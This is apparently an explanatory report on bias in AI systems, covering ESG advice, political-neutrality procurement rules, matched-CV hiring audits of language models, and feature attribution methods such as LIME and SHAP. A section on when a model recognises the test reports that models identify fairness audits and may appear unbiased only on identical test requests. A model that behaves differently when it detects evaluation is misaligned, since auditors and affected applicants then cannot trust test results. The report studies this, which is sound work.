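| Expected annual return, ESG portfolio | 5.20% | 6.60% |

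The private investors' figures imply that choosing the ESG portfolio for a $10,000 investment would cost about $3,300 over ten years, while the models' figures imply a cost of about $360. A customer who asked a model for advice could therefore get a very different idea of what investing by their principles would cost. The survey doesn't establish who is right about future returns. The models were also answering a questionnaire in an assigned role, so the objection to forced choices applies here too.

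Li and Yu also looked for an effect on professional work by examining more than 36,000 stock analyst reports from 2023 and 2024, using software to detect text written by AI. After analysts began using AI, they became more likely to recommend companies with high ESG scores. They did not become more optimistic about companies with low scores, so a general rise in optimism can't explain the change.

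This evidence is only suggestive, because the analysts chose when to adopt AI. Those who did may have been changing their views on ESG anyway, or their employers may have been asking for more coverage of it. A firm could test this by giving a random half of its analysts access to a model and comparing the two groups' recommendations. The models' expected returns also varied much less than the investors'. If many analysts rely on similar models, they may make the same mistakes, much as employers who share hiring software can reject the same applicants.

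### Whether neutrality is possible

Buyl and colleagues argue that nobody can define a neutral model without taking a political position. They draw on philosophers including Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, who rejected the idea of ideological neutrality, and Chantal Mouffe, who thinks democracy needs open competition between opposing views. On this account, a government that requires neutrality gets to decide where the centre is and can abuse that power. Buyl and colleagues would prefer that companies disclose the choices that shape a model's outlook and that regulators prevent one or a few models from dominating.

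The US government takes the opposite view for the models it buys. An executive order of July 2025 requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma", which supports the worry that a neutrality rule will reflect the politics of whoever writes it.

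There is a reasonable case for some such rule, because a civil servant who asks for a summary of immigration policy hasn't asked to be persuaded and may not notice if the summary favours one side. Models do favour one side on some subjects. Amayuelas and colleagues had another model judge whether pairs of requests, one for each side of an issue, received equally good help. By this measure, help was uneven in 14.5% of pairs, most often on gender, immigration and climate change, and it favoured the same side in all 11 models. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), the *Washington Post* tested models on about 29 sensitive issues and found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47%, but never right-leaning views alone.

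Industry groups objected that the government's proposed contract terms were too vague to follow. According to 商傳媒, the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, said perfect accuracy is impossible because language models produce probable answers. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts. Palantir and Nvidia also criticised the draft terms (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

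The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, then softened its terms. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause in effect since 19 October 2026 no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

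The executive order remains in force alongside this clause. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions on the White House's "unbiased AI principles", effective immediately. According to Harper, a Pentagon memo of 20 October says compliance is mandatory and gives contracting staff template wording that they can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

Some of the dispute comes from treating neutrality as a single property. An auditor can check whether a model helps both sides of an argument equally well without deciding where the political centre is. That test suits questions such as how many immigrants a country should admit, where the answer depends on how people weigh different goods. Where the evidence favours one side, equal treatment would make the answer less accurate. Sorting questions into these two groups takes judgement, as does choosing between the two fairness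 worldviews. When people disagree about the sorting, the executive order's demands for truth and for neutrality can conflict.

Even a modest test of impartiality would need many versions of each question. An agency that asks each question only once, in plain English, could approve a model that takes the opposite position when a user writes "illegal immigrants" or asks in Spanish.

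## Testing from outside with matched applications

A questionnaire can suggest what a model favours, but an employer needs to know how the model treats applicants. The most direct way to find out is to give it matched applications that differ only in a trait such as race. Economists developed this method to study human recruiters, and researchers now use it on language models that screen CVs.

### From newspaper adverts to 108 large employers

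Employment records can't show whether recruiters discriminate, because recruiters see things about applicants that the records leave out. To avoid this problem, some researchers sent pairs of trained actors, one from a minority and one White, to job interviews. But the actors in each pair still differed in other ways, and they knew the purpose of the study.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, usually sending four to each. Two of the four had names such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other two had names such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. They assigned the names at random, so only the names could explain a consistent difference in the replies.

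Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, so White applicants needed about 10 applications to get one call and Black applicants about 15. Stronger CVs raised the callback rate by 27% for White names but by only 8% for Black names, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

Most of the adverts provided no evidence about discrimination, because 83% of the employers called nobody. The evidence came from the employers who treated the two groups differently, with about 8.4% of all employers favouring the White applicants and 3.5% favouring the Black ones.

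Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Bommasani and colleagues used this study for comparison with shared hiring software. Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 108 companies, usually four pairs for each job, with one Black and one White name in each pair. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points.

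The researchers applied to up to 125 jobs per company, so they could also look for discrimination by particular employers. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, though about one of the 23 is expected to be a false positive. Men and women had almost the same contact rate overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average across many AI models can hide opposite gaps in the same way.

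### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this experiment to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and gave it the employer, job title, location and date of a real entry-level vacancy. The model then read one invented candidate's profile and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview. The profiles came in pairs that differed only in the candidate's name, with one name associated with Black Americans and the other with White Americans. Education, work history, age and sex were the same. Each model judged four pairs for each of 6,006 vacancies, or 24,024 pairs in total.

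The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave the same answer to both candidates in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396, called discordant pairs, it said yes only to the White-named candidate 953 times and only to the Black-named candidate 443 times. The gap between the groups is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such an uneven split. If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. With b for the pairs that favour one group and c for those that favour the other, the test statistic is

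χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 186 almost never. The statistic depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the gap. A test with the same proportions but only 240 pairs would give about ten discordant pairs in one direction and four in the other. Its statistic would be (6 − 1)² / 14 = 1.8, which chance could easily explain.

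The four pairs for one vacancy are not fully independent, since a model may treat all applicants for the same job alike. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of whole vacancies and recalculated the gap, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

The table shows six of the 14 models. A positive gap means the model favoured White names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names. The last column shows the result of applying McNemar's formula to the published counts.

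| Model (release) | Answered yes | Only White-named accepted | Only Black-named accepted | Gap in points | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (November 2024) | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | 1.6 |
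| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 104 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven significantly favoured Black names even after a correction for testing 14 models, two did so only before the correction, and four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

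This is strong evidence about each model's answers to this particular prompt. The evidence for a reversal between generations is weaker, because only one model dates from 2023. That model also accepted 91% of candidates. It rejected about 8% of White-named candidates and 10% of Black-named ones, which gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.98. It would have passed the four-fifths rule, although the matched test leaves little doubt that the names affected its decisions.

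Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training first pushed models towards minority candidates and later towards neutrality. They did not compare base models with finished ones, so this remains a hypothesis. Release date can't be the whole explanation, since the two Llama models came out four months apart and have very different gaps.

### Why one pair is not enough

A single pair is enough to test a fixed formula like the insurer's, which always returns the same score for the same inputs. Language models are less predictable. GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no gap between the groups, yet it gave different answers to the two candidates in 7.4% of pairs, so a rejected applicant who reapplied under another name and got an interview would have only weak evidence of racial bias.

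A model can treat individual names differently without consistently favoring or penalizing a group. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models with Indian surnames and found no overall penalty for those associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. But one DeepSeek model scored a surgeon's CV at 30 out of 100 under one of these surnames and at 70 under another surname. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. An auditor who published only the surgeon's scores would misrepresent the model.

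A model may also give different answers to the same request. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite research on six models in which 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated medical requests led to a different action. They recommend measuring this "noise floor" before interpreting any difference between patients. Random changes should fall about equally on both sides, so they add discordant pairs but cannot explain a split as uneven as 953 to 443.

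### How the question can reverse the result

Most of the recent models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women when deciding whom to interview. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated higher salaries for men on average. The study used 2,484 anonymised CVs, with male and female versions of each for six ethnic groups. Each model judged them in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate for men was between 0.98% and 2.82% higher in all ten combinations of model and role.

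GPT-4o-mini appears in both studies. It favoured women by 1.85 points when choosing candidates for interview, but in the role of an ordinary recruiter it estimated salaries $899 higher for men on average. An auditor who tested only one of these outputs could conclude that the model favours women or that it favours men, depending on which output they tested.

The salary comparison has a weakness, because the male versions also used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 CVs with otherwise identical wording. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one in the senior expert's role.

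Earlier models showed the same contrast between hiring and pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports tests in which models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were generally more likely to hire women but recommended paying them less.

Comparing candidates side by side may give a different result from judging them one at a time. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models invented requests for financial help. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names. When the models ranked several requests together, those with Asian names placed 0.067 positions lower than those with White names, and there was no gap between Black and White names. These effects are small, but they suggest that the results of earlier audits may have differed partly because the models were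 given different tasks.

### An audit that found no gap

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two models with public weights, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and three closed ones, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each field, they presented each of 12 invented profiles under 40 different names. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

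The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and female names with male ones. Chance alone would make about two of the 36 look significant at the usual 5% level, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the gaps was statistically significant.

A study can also find no gap because it is too small or badly designed. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by planting gaps of known size in the data and seeing whether the analysis found them. In the triage rankings, a planted gap of 0.50 came out as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. The analysis could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero, and the effects in dispute are about that small.

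Equivalence bounds are a stronger check. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest gap worth ruling out, and then tests whether the data exclude anything larger. A nonsignificant result from an ordinary test doesn't rule out a large gap, because the confidence interval may include both that gap and zero. Here the margins were the sizes of Lukk's effects, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions.

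In the hiring ratings, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White ones, with a standard error of 0.023. This difference is equivalent to one Black applicant in 21 scoring a whole point higher. The upper end of the 90% confidence interval is 0.047 + 1.645 × 0.023, or about 0.084, which is just below the margin of 0.090. The data therefore rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's, but not a smaller one.

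The first set of hiring rankings was too small to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions for Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they collected four times as many additional rankings after seeing this result. With all the data combined, any penalty is at most 0.052 positions.

They did not extend the lending and triage rankings. The smallest gap the tests could reliably detect was 0.132 positions for lending, about twice the margin, and 0.232 for triage, about three and a half times the margin. Finding no gap in these rankings is weak evidence that none exists, since the tests could easily have missed a penalty of the size Lukk reported.

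### The order of the candidates

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's place by 0.11 positions. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest gap between demographic groups. The order of the candidates therefore mattered about as much as any demographic trait, but not demonstrably more, because the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

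Other models favour candidates who come later. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. Two of them chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) looked at the same problem outside hiring and reports that when two answers swapped places, four models kept choosing the same position in 24% to 53% of pairs.

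An employer can't correct for the effect of candidate order with a fixed adjustment, because the direction of the effect depends on the model and the task. It can instead present the candidates in several orders and average the results. An auditor has to make sure each group appears equally often in each position, or the effect of order may look like an effect of race.

Application quality also has to be matched across names. When Vohra and Ravikiran tried new wordings of their instructions, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower under one wording. They then found that a mistake in their schedule had attached Black names to weaker applications. Once they compared the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01 points.

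### When a model recognises the test

A recruiter who received four identical CVs under different names would suspect a test. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether models also identify such requests as tests by showing each model its earlier request in a new session and asking what the request was for. The model either chose from a list or answered in its own words.

| How the four applications differed | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
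|---|---|---|
| Only in names signalling race | 100% | 89% |
| Only in a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| In quality, and in names signalling race | 70% | 2% |
| In quality, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

Models chose "fairness test" from the list for 74% of requests that contained no contrast between groups, so the list itself seems to have prompted the answer. The answers models give in their own words are probably more reliable. In those, models usually recognise a test when the applications are otherwise identical, but seldom when they also differ in quality.

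A biased model could look fair if it detects the test. In Lukk's study, models divided $10,000 among people asking for help. When the requests differed only in names signalling race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it did so in only 2% of cases, and the average gap between White and other names rose from $36 to $121.

But a model that treats identical requests equally isn't necessarily hiding a preference. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models ranked all four applications equally whenever only the names differed, and whenever only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. The instructions allowed ties, so a tie was a sensible answer. A ranking of identical applications reveals little about how a model would rank real ones.

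This problem is less serious for Gao and colleagues' audit, because their models saw one candidate at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran's models described single-application requests in their own words, they almost never called them fairness tests.

### How far the two audits conflict

Gao and colleagues found significant gaps in most of the models they tested, while Vohra and Ravikiran found none in theirs. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why.

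| | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | 5, all recent |
| Hiring material | Candidates for 6,006 vacancies | 12 profiles under 40 names |
| Black–White comparison in the yes-or-no test | 24,024 pairs per model | 120 applications per group and model |
| Formats | Yes or no | Rating, yes or no, ranking |

Neither audit found a recent model that penalised Black names in hiring. They also partly agree on the direction of any remaining gap. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, ratings leaned slightly towards Black names in four of the five models. One of the four was Qwen3.5-397B, the only model in both audits, and it also favoured Black names in Gao and colleagues' test, by 1.04 points.

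The real conflict is in the yes-or-no decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran's five models together judged 600 hiring applications with Black names and 600 with White names. The estimated gap was 0.2 percentage points against Black names, or about one decision. The confidence interval excludes an average advantage for Black applicants of one point or more across the five models.

The most likely explanation is the choice of applications. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the candidate is near the borderline, and 12 profiles may include very few such candidates. Even when Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model still shortlisted the candidate every time, though its average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. Gao and colleagues used a much wider range of vacancies and candidates, which probably included more borderline candidates. Qwen3.5-397B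 changed its answer with the name in 5.6% of their pairs.

The different results could also come from the models, since four of the five that Vohra and Ravikiran tested were not in the earlier audit. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run those models on Gao and colleagues' applications. Until then, the larger audit is better evidence that some models respond to names, and the smaller one that the effect doesn't appear everywhere.

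Vohra and Ravikiran's title, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, overstates their results. They found no significant demographic gap in any of the three formats, so changing the format did not change their verdict. The reversals in the aid requests and between hiring and pay support the title better.

In medicine, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races and sexes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Estimates of pain severity differed between groups by less than one point out of ten. The findings on opioid decisions were less certain, because their first study, of four models, could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

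### What matched applications cannot show

A matched test can show that a name changed the decisions, but not why. GPT-3.5-turbo might have picked up a preference from its training text or in post-training, and its answers would look the same either way. Besides race, a name may suggest social class, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between the callback rate for a first name and the education of mothers who chose it. Testing other cues, such as dialect or club membership, can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Researchers can test only the traits they think of, unless they automate the search for others.

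The method also misses discrimination through proxies, such as the insurer's use of employment gaps. A matched test gives the man and the woman the same gap, or no gap, which removes the difference that produces the disparity.

Audits of language models usually test a bare model with the researcher's own prompt, whereas an employer buys a product with its own instructions, inputs and cut-off score. These choices can matter more than the applicant's identity. In Young and Matthews's study, the same White male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and how it was set up. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off score best matching a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. Gaps between groups that are absent with a simple prompt can also appear when an employer adds details about the company.

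Outsiders can test a product in use by sending matched applications through the employer's website, as Kline and colleagues did. They left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection, and where a website included a personality test, they made sure the invented applicants passed. But the employer's reply depends on both the software and the recruiters, so the test doesn't show which of them caused a gap between groups. Such a test can also miss bias that appears only after the first contact, or among applicants who are stronger or weaker than the invented ones.

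## Attributing a decision to its inputs

A matched test on the insurer's model would show that removing the employment gap raises an applicant's score from 0.62 to 0.73, but not how much the applicant's experience and certificate counted. Feature attribution is meant to show how much each input counted, by dividing a model's output for one case among its inputs.

This is easy when a formula only adds up its inputs. Each input contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the insurer's average applicant has three years of experience, half of all applicants have the certificate and a quarter have an employment gap. The average z is then 0.175, and the applicant with four years, a certificate and a gap has a z of 0.5. The difference of 0.325 divides as follows:

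- Experience: 0.3 × (4 − 3) = +0.3
- Certificate: 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.4
- Employment gap: −0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.375

The most widely used methods feed the model many altered versions of the case and record its outputs, because a neural network has no single weight for each input.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A complicated model may behave almost like a simple formula if one looks only at cases very similar to the applicant's. LIME finds that formula in four steps:

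1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a CV.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. It fits a formula with a small number of inputs to the model's outputs. The weights in that formula are the explanation.

The fitting step makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

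Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output for it and g(z) is the simple formula's output. The closeness weight π(z) equals exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was 94% accurate on posts outside its training data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Nobody would have learned this from the accuracy figure. An employer could use LIME in the same way to find that a model assessing CVs relied on a word such as "women's".

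The size of the neighbourhood can change the explanation. Suppose a lender's score rises with the size of the requested loan up to $10,000 and then falls steeply. For someone who asks for $9,000, a narrow neighbourhood gives the loan size a positive weight, but a wide one may give it a negative weight. The random choice of copies also affects the explanation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no simple formula that fits if the model is very irregular even close to the case. The software can measure how well the formula fits, so a company that reports LIME weights can also report the fit.

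### SHAP: sharing out the score

Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a 1953 formula from game theory that divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

Imagine that someone reveals the applicant's details one at a time, in random order, and recalculates the expected score after each. An input's Shapley value is the average change when its turn comes, taken over all possible orders:

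φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

- φⱼ is the share of the score that goes to input j.
- n is the number of inputs.
- S is a set of inputs already revealed, not including j. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- |S| is the number of inputs in S.
- The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by all those below it, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! counts as 1.
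- v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and something else fills in the rest.
- S ∪ {j} is the same set with j added.

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. Twenty inputs form over a million sets, so software usually uses a sample.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only one solution in a broad class of attribution methods has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the shares add up exactly to the difference between the score and the average. SHAP uses this solution, but someone must first decide what fills in the unrevealed inputs. That decision can change the result completely, so the proof can make SHAP look like the only correct answer when it is not.

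### Postcode and ethnicity

Suppose a lender's records list each applicant's postcode and ethnicity, both coded as 0 or 1. The two values always match, and half the applicants have a 1 for both. The model receives both inputs but ignores ethnicity, and its score equals the postcode value. An applicant with a 1 for both therefore scores 1, compared with an average of 0.5.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through this case with two unnamed inputs. The missing values can come from the whole population, regardless of what is known about the applicant, or only from people who share the applicant's known values, which preserves the correlations in the data.

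| Inputs revealed | Average score, filled in independently | Average score, filled in from correlations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Ethnicity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conventions differ only in the third row, where ethnicity is known. The average score stays at 0.5 if the postcode is drawn from the whole population, but the score is always 1 if the postcode is drawn from people of the same ethnicity.

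Two inputs can be revealed in two orders, each with a weight of ½. Filled in independently, the shares are:

- Postcode: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- Ethnicity: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

Filled in from correlations, they are:

- Postcode: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25
- Ethnicity: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

Independent filling measures how the score would change if somebody changed one input and left the others alone. Correlated filling measures how much learning one fact about a person would change the score we expect for them. Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model should use independent filling, because correlated filling can give credit to an input the model never uses.

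The choice of filling method matters for detecting disparate treatment. Suppose a rival lender's model scores people by ethnicity and ignores postcode. It gives every real applicant the same score as the first model, but only the rival's model treats people differently because of their ethnicity. Independent filling reveals this difference, giving ethnicity 0 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. Correlated filling gives each input 0.25 in both models, so the results are identical.

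An attribution of 0 for ethnicity is no evidence against disparate impact. At the first lender, everyone in one group scores 1 and everyone in the other scores 0, so it approves only one group. The 0.25 from correlated filling shows that ethnicity and the score are connected, but it does not measure the gap between the groups. Comparing their approval rates measures that gap and needs no attribution method. Most lenders also leave ethnicity out of the model's inputs. A standard attribution would then list only the postcode, and the reader would have to recognise it as a proxy for ethnicity.

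Independent filling also has a drawback. It creates people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Correlated filling avoids this but requires good estimates of how all the inputs vary together. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two conventions agree only when the inputs are independent, which is rare in data about people.

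*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which takes account of what causes what and separates an input's direct and indirect effects. If ethnicity influences where people live, perhaps because of past housing discrimination, ethnicity gets 0.25 in the first lender's model, all of it indirect. If some third factor determines both ethnicity and postcode, ethnicity gets 0. This version comes closest to what many people mean when they ask whether a model disadvantages someone because of ethnicity. However, the records are the same in both cases, so the lender needs other evidence for its causal claim.

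### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a case's inputs that would have led to a different decision. If those inputs are x, the explanation gives the smallest change v for which the decision at x + v differs from the decision at x.

The insurer's threshold of 0.65 corresponds to a z of about 0.62. The rejected applicant has a z of 0.5 and needs another 0.12. Either about five more months of experience (0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4 years) or having no employment gap would be enough. To say which change is smaller, someone has to choose how many months of experience count as equal to a gap. The applicant can make only the first change, because the gap is in the past.

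The applicant could not have learned this from a list of contributions. But the advice is useful only to someone who accepts the decision and wants a better result next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish this aim from contesting a decision, where the person believes the decision was wrong and wants it overturned.

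They argue that counterfactuals give weak grounds for a challenge. The applicant could object that someone with five more months of experience is practically the same and would have got the interview. If two people this similar deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but that could be the other person. LIME leads to a similar problem. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, most people would suspect a mistake in the model, but that mistake may not have affected the decision on their own application.

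Freiesleben and colleagues describe three better kinds of evidence. A person can show that the company recorded something incorrectly. If the applicant never had an employment gap, for example, the insurer should offer the interview under its own rule. The person can also produce decisive evidence that the model ignored, as when a student accused of cheating can prove they didn't. Or they can show that equally well-supported models would have decided differently. None of these arguments depends on an attribution, although an attribution can help someone decide which record to check first.

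If a recruiter makes the final decision, an explanation of the model covers only part of that decision. The applicant also needs to know how the recruiter used the score, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out.

### Why an attribution may say little about the model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive attribution for income doesn't guarantee that a higher income would raise the score, and that an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that income is irrelevant, although people often interpret attributions in these ways.

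Suppose a model's only input is income, and it gives an applicant the average score, 0.5. The shares attributed to the inputs must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so income gets 0. But at the applicant's income, the score could be rising steeply with income, falling steeply or not changing at all. The attribution compares the applicant with the whole population, whereas the applicant wants to know how a small rise in income would change the score.

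The theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference from the average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on that input's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method often used for neural networks.

Suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to decide whether a higher income raises or lowers the score. Let specificity be the auditor's guaranteed chance of being right when it raises the score, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance when it lowers it. The theorem states that

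specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the auditor is guaranteed nothing better than guessing.

The guarantee has to hold for every model the company might have built, including very odd ones, so attributions might still work well on the models companies actually train. The theorem also assumes a flexible type of model, such as a neural network, and does not apply to a formula like the insurer's. Bilodeau and colleagues tested how attributions perform in practice by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They checked whether attributions showed which way to change an input, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and two other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of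 the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images. The networks for tabular data were small, so the results may not carry over to every commercial system, but they suggest that the problem the theorem describes also occurs in trained models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether moving an input by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε, and that the output can never change faster than L per unit of input. With n randomly chosen values of the input, the chance of detecting such a change is at least

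1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. If ten inputs can change together, the auditor needs roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. The company can easily run its own model that many times, but an applicant who can submit only one form cannot.

The limit L matters for other explanations too. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other cases. It proves that SHAP is not informative about a decision tree, a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, if the tree can be of any size. SHAP becomes informative once people know that the tree is small. Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Learning that 4.4 years of experience would have been enough does not establish that five years would be, unless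 one also knows that the model's output doesn't change abruptly. A company could make its explanations more useful by disclosing such limits, or by using a model simple enough to read directly.

### When explanations disagree

A company that tries several methods may get different explanations for the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, 21 of whom had run into conflicting explanations. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

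Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. They scored how closely each pair of methods agreed on the ranking of the inputs, with 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, ten of the 15 pairs had negative scores for several of the defendants. Agreement was worse for a model that classified news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed more closely on images, scoring 0.90 when both divided the pictures into the same patches.

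When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know.

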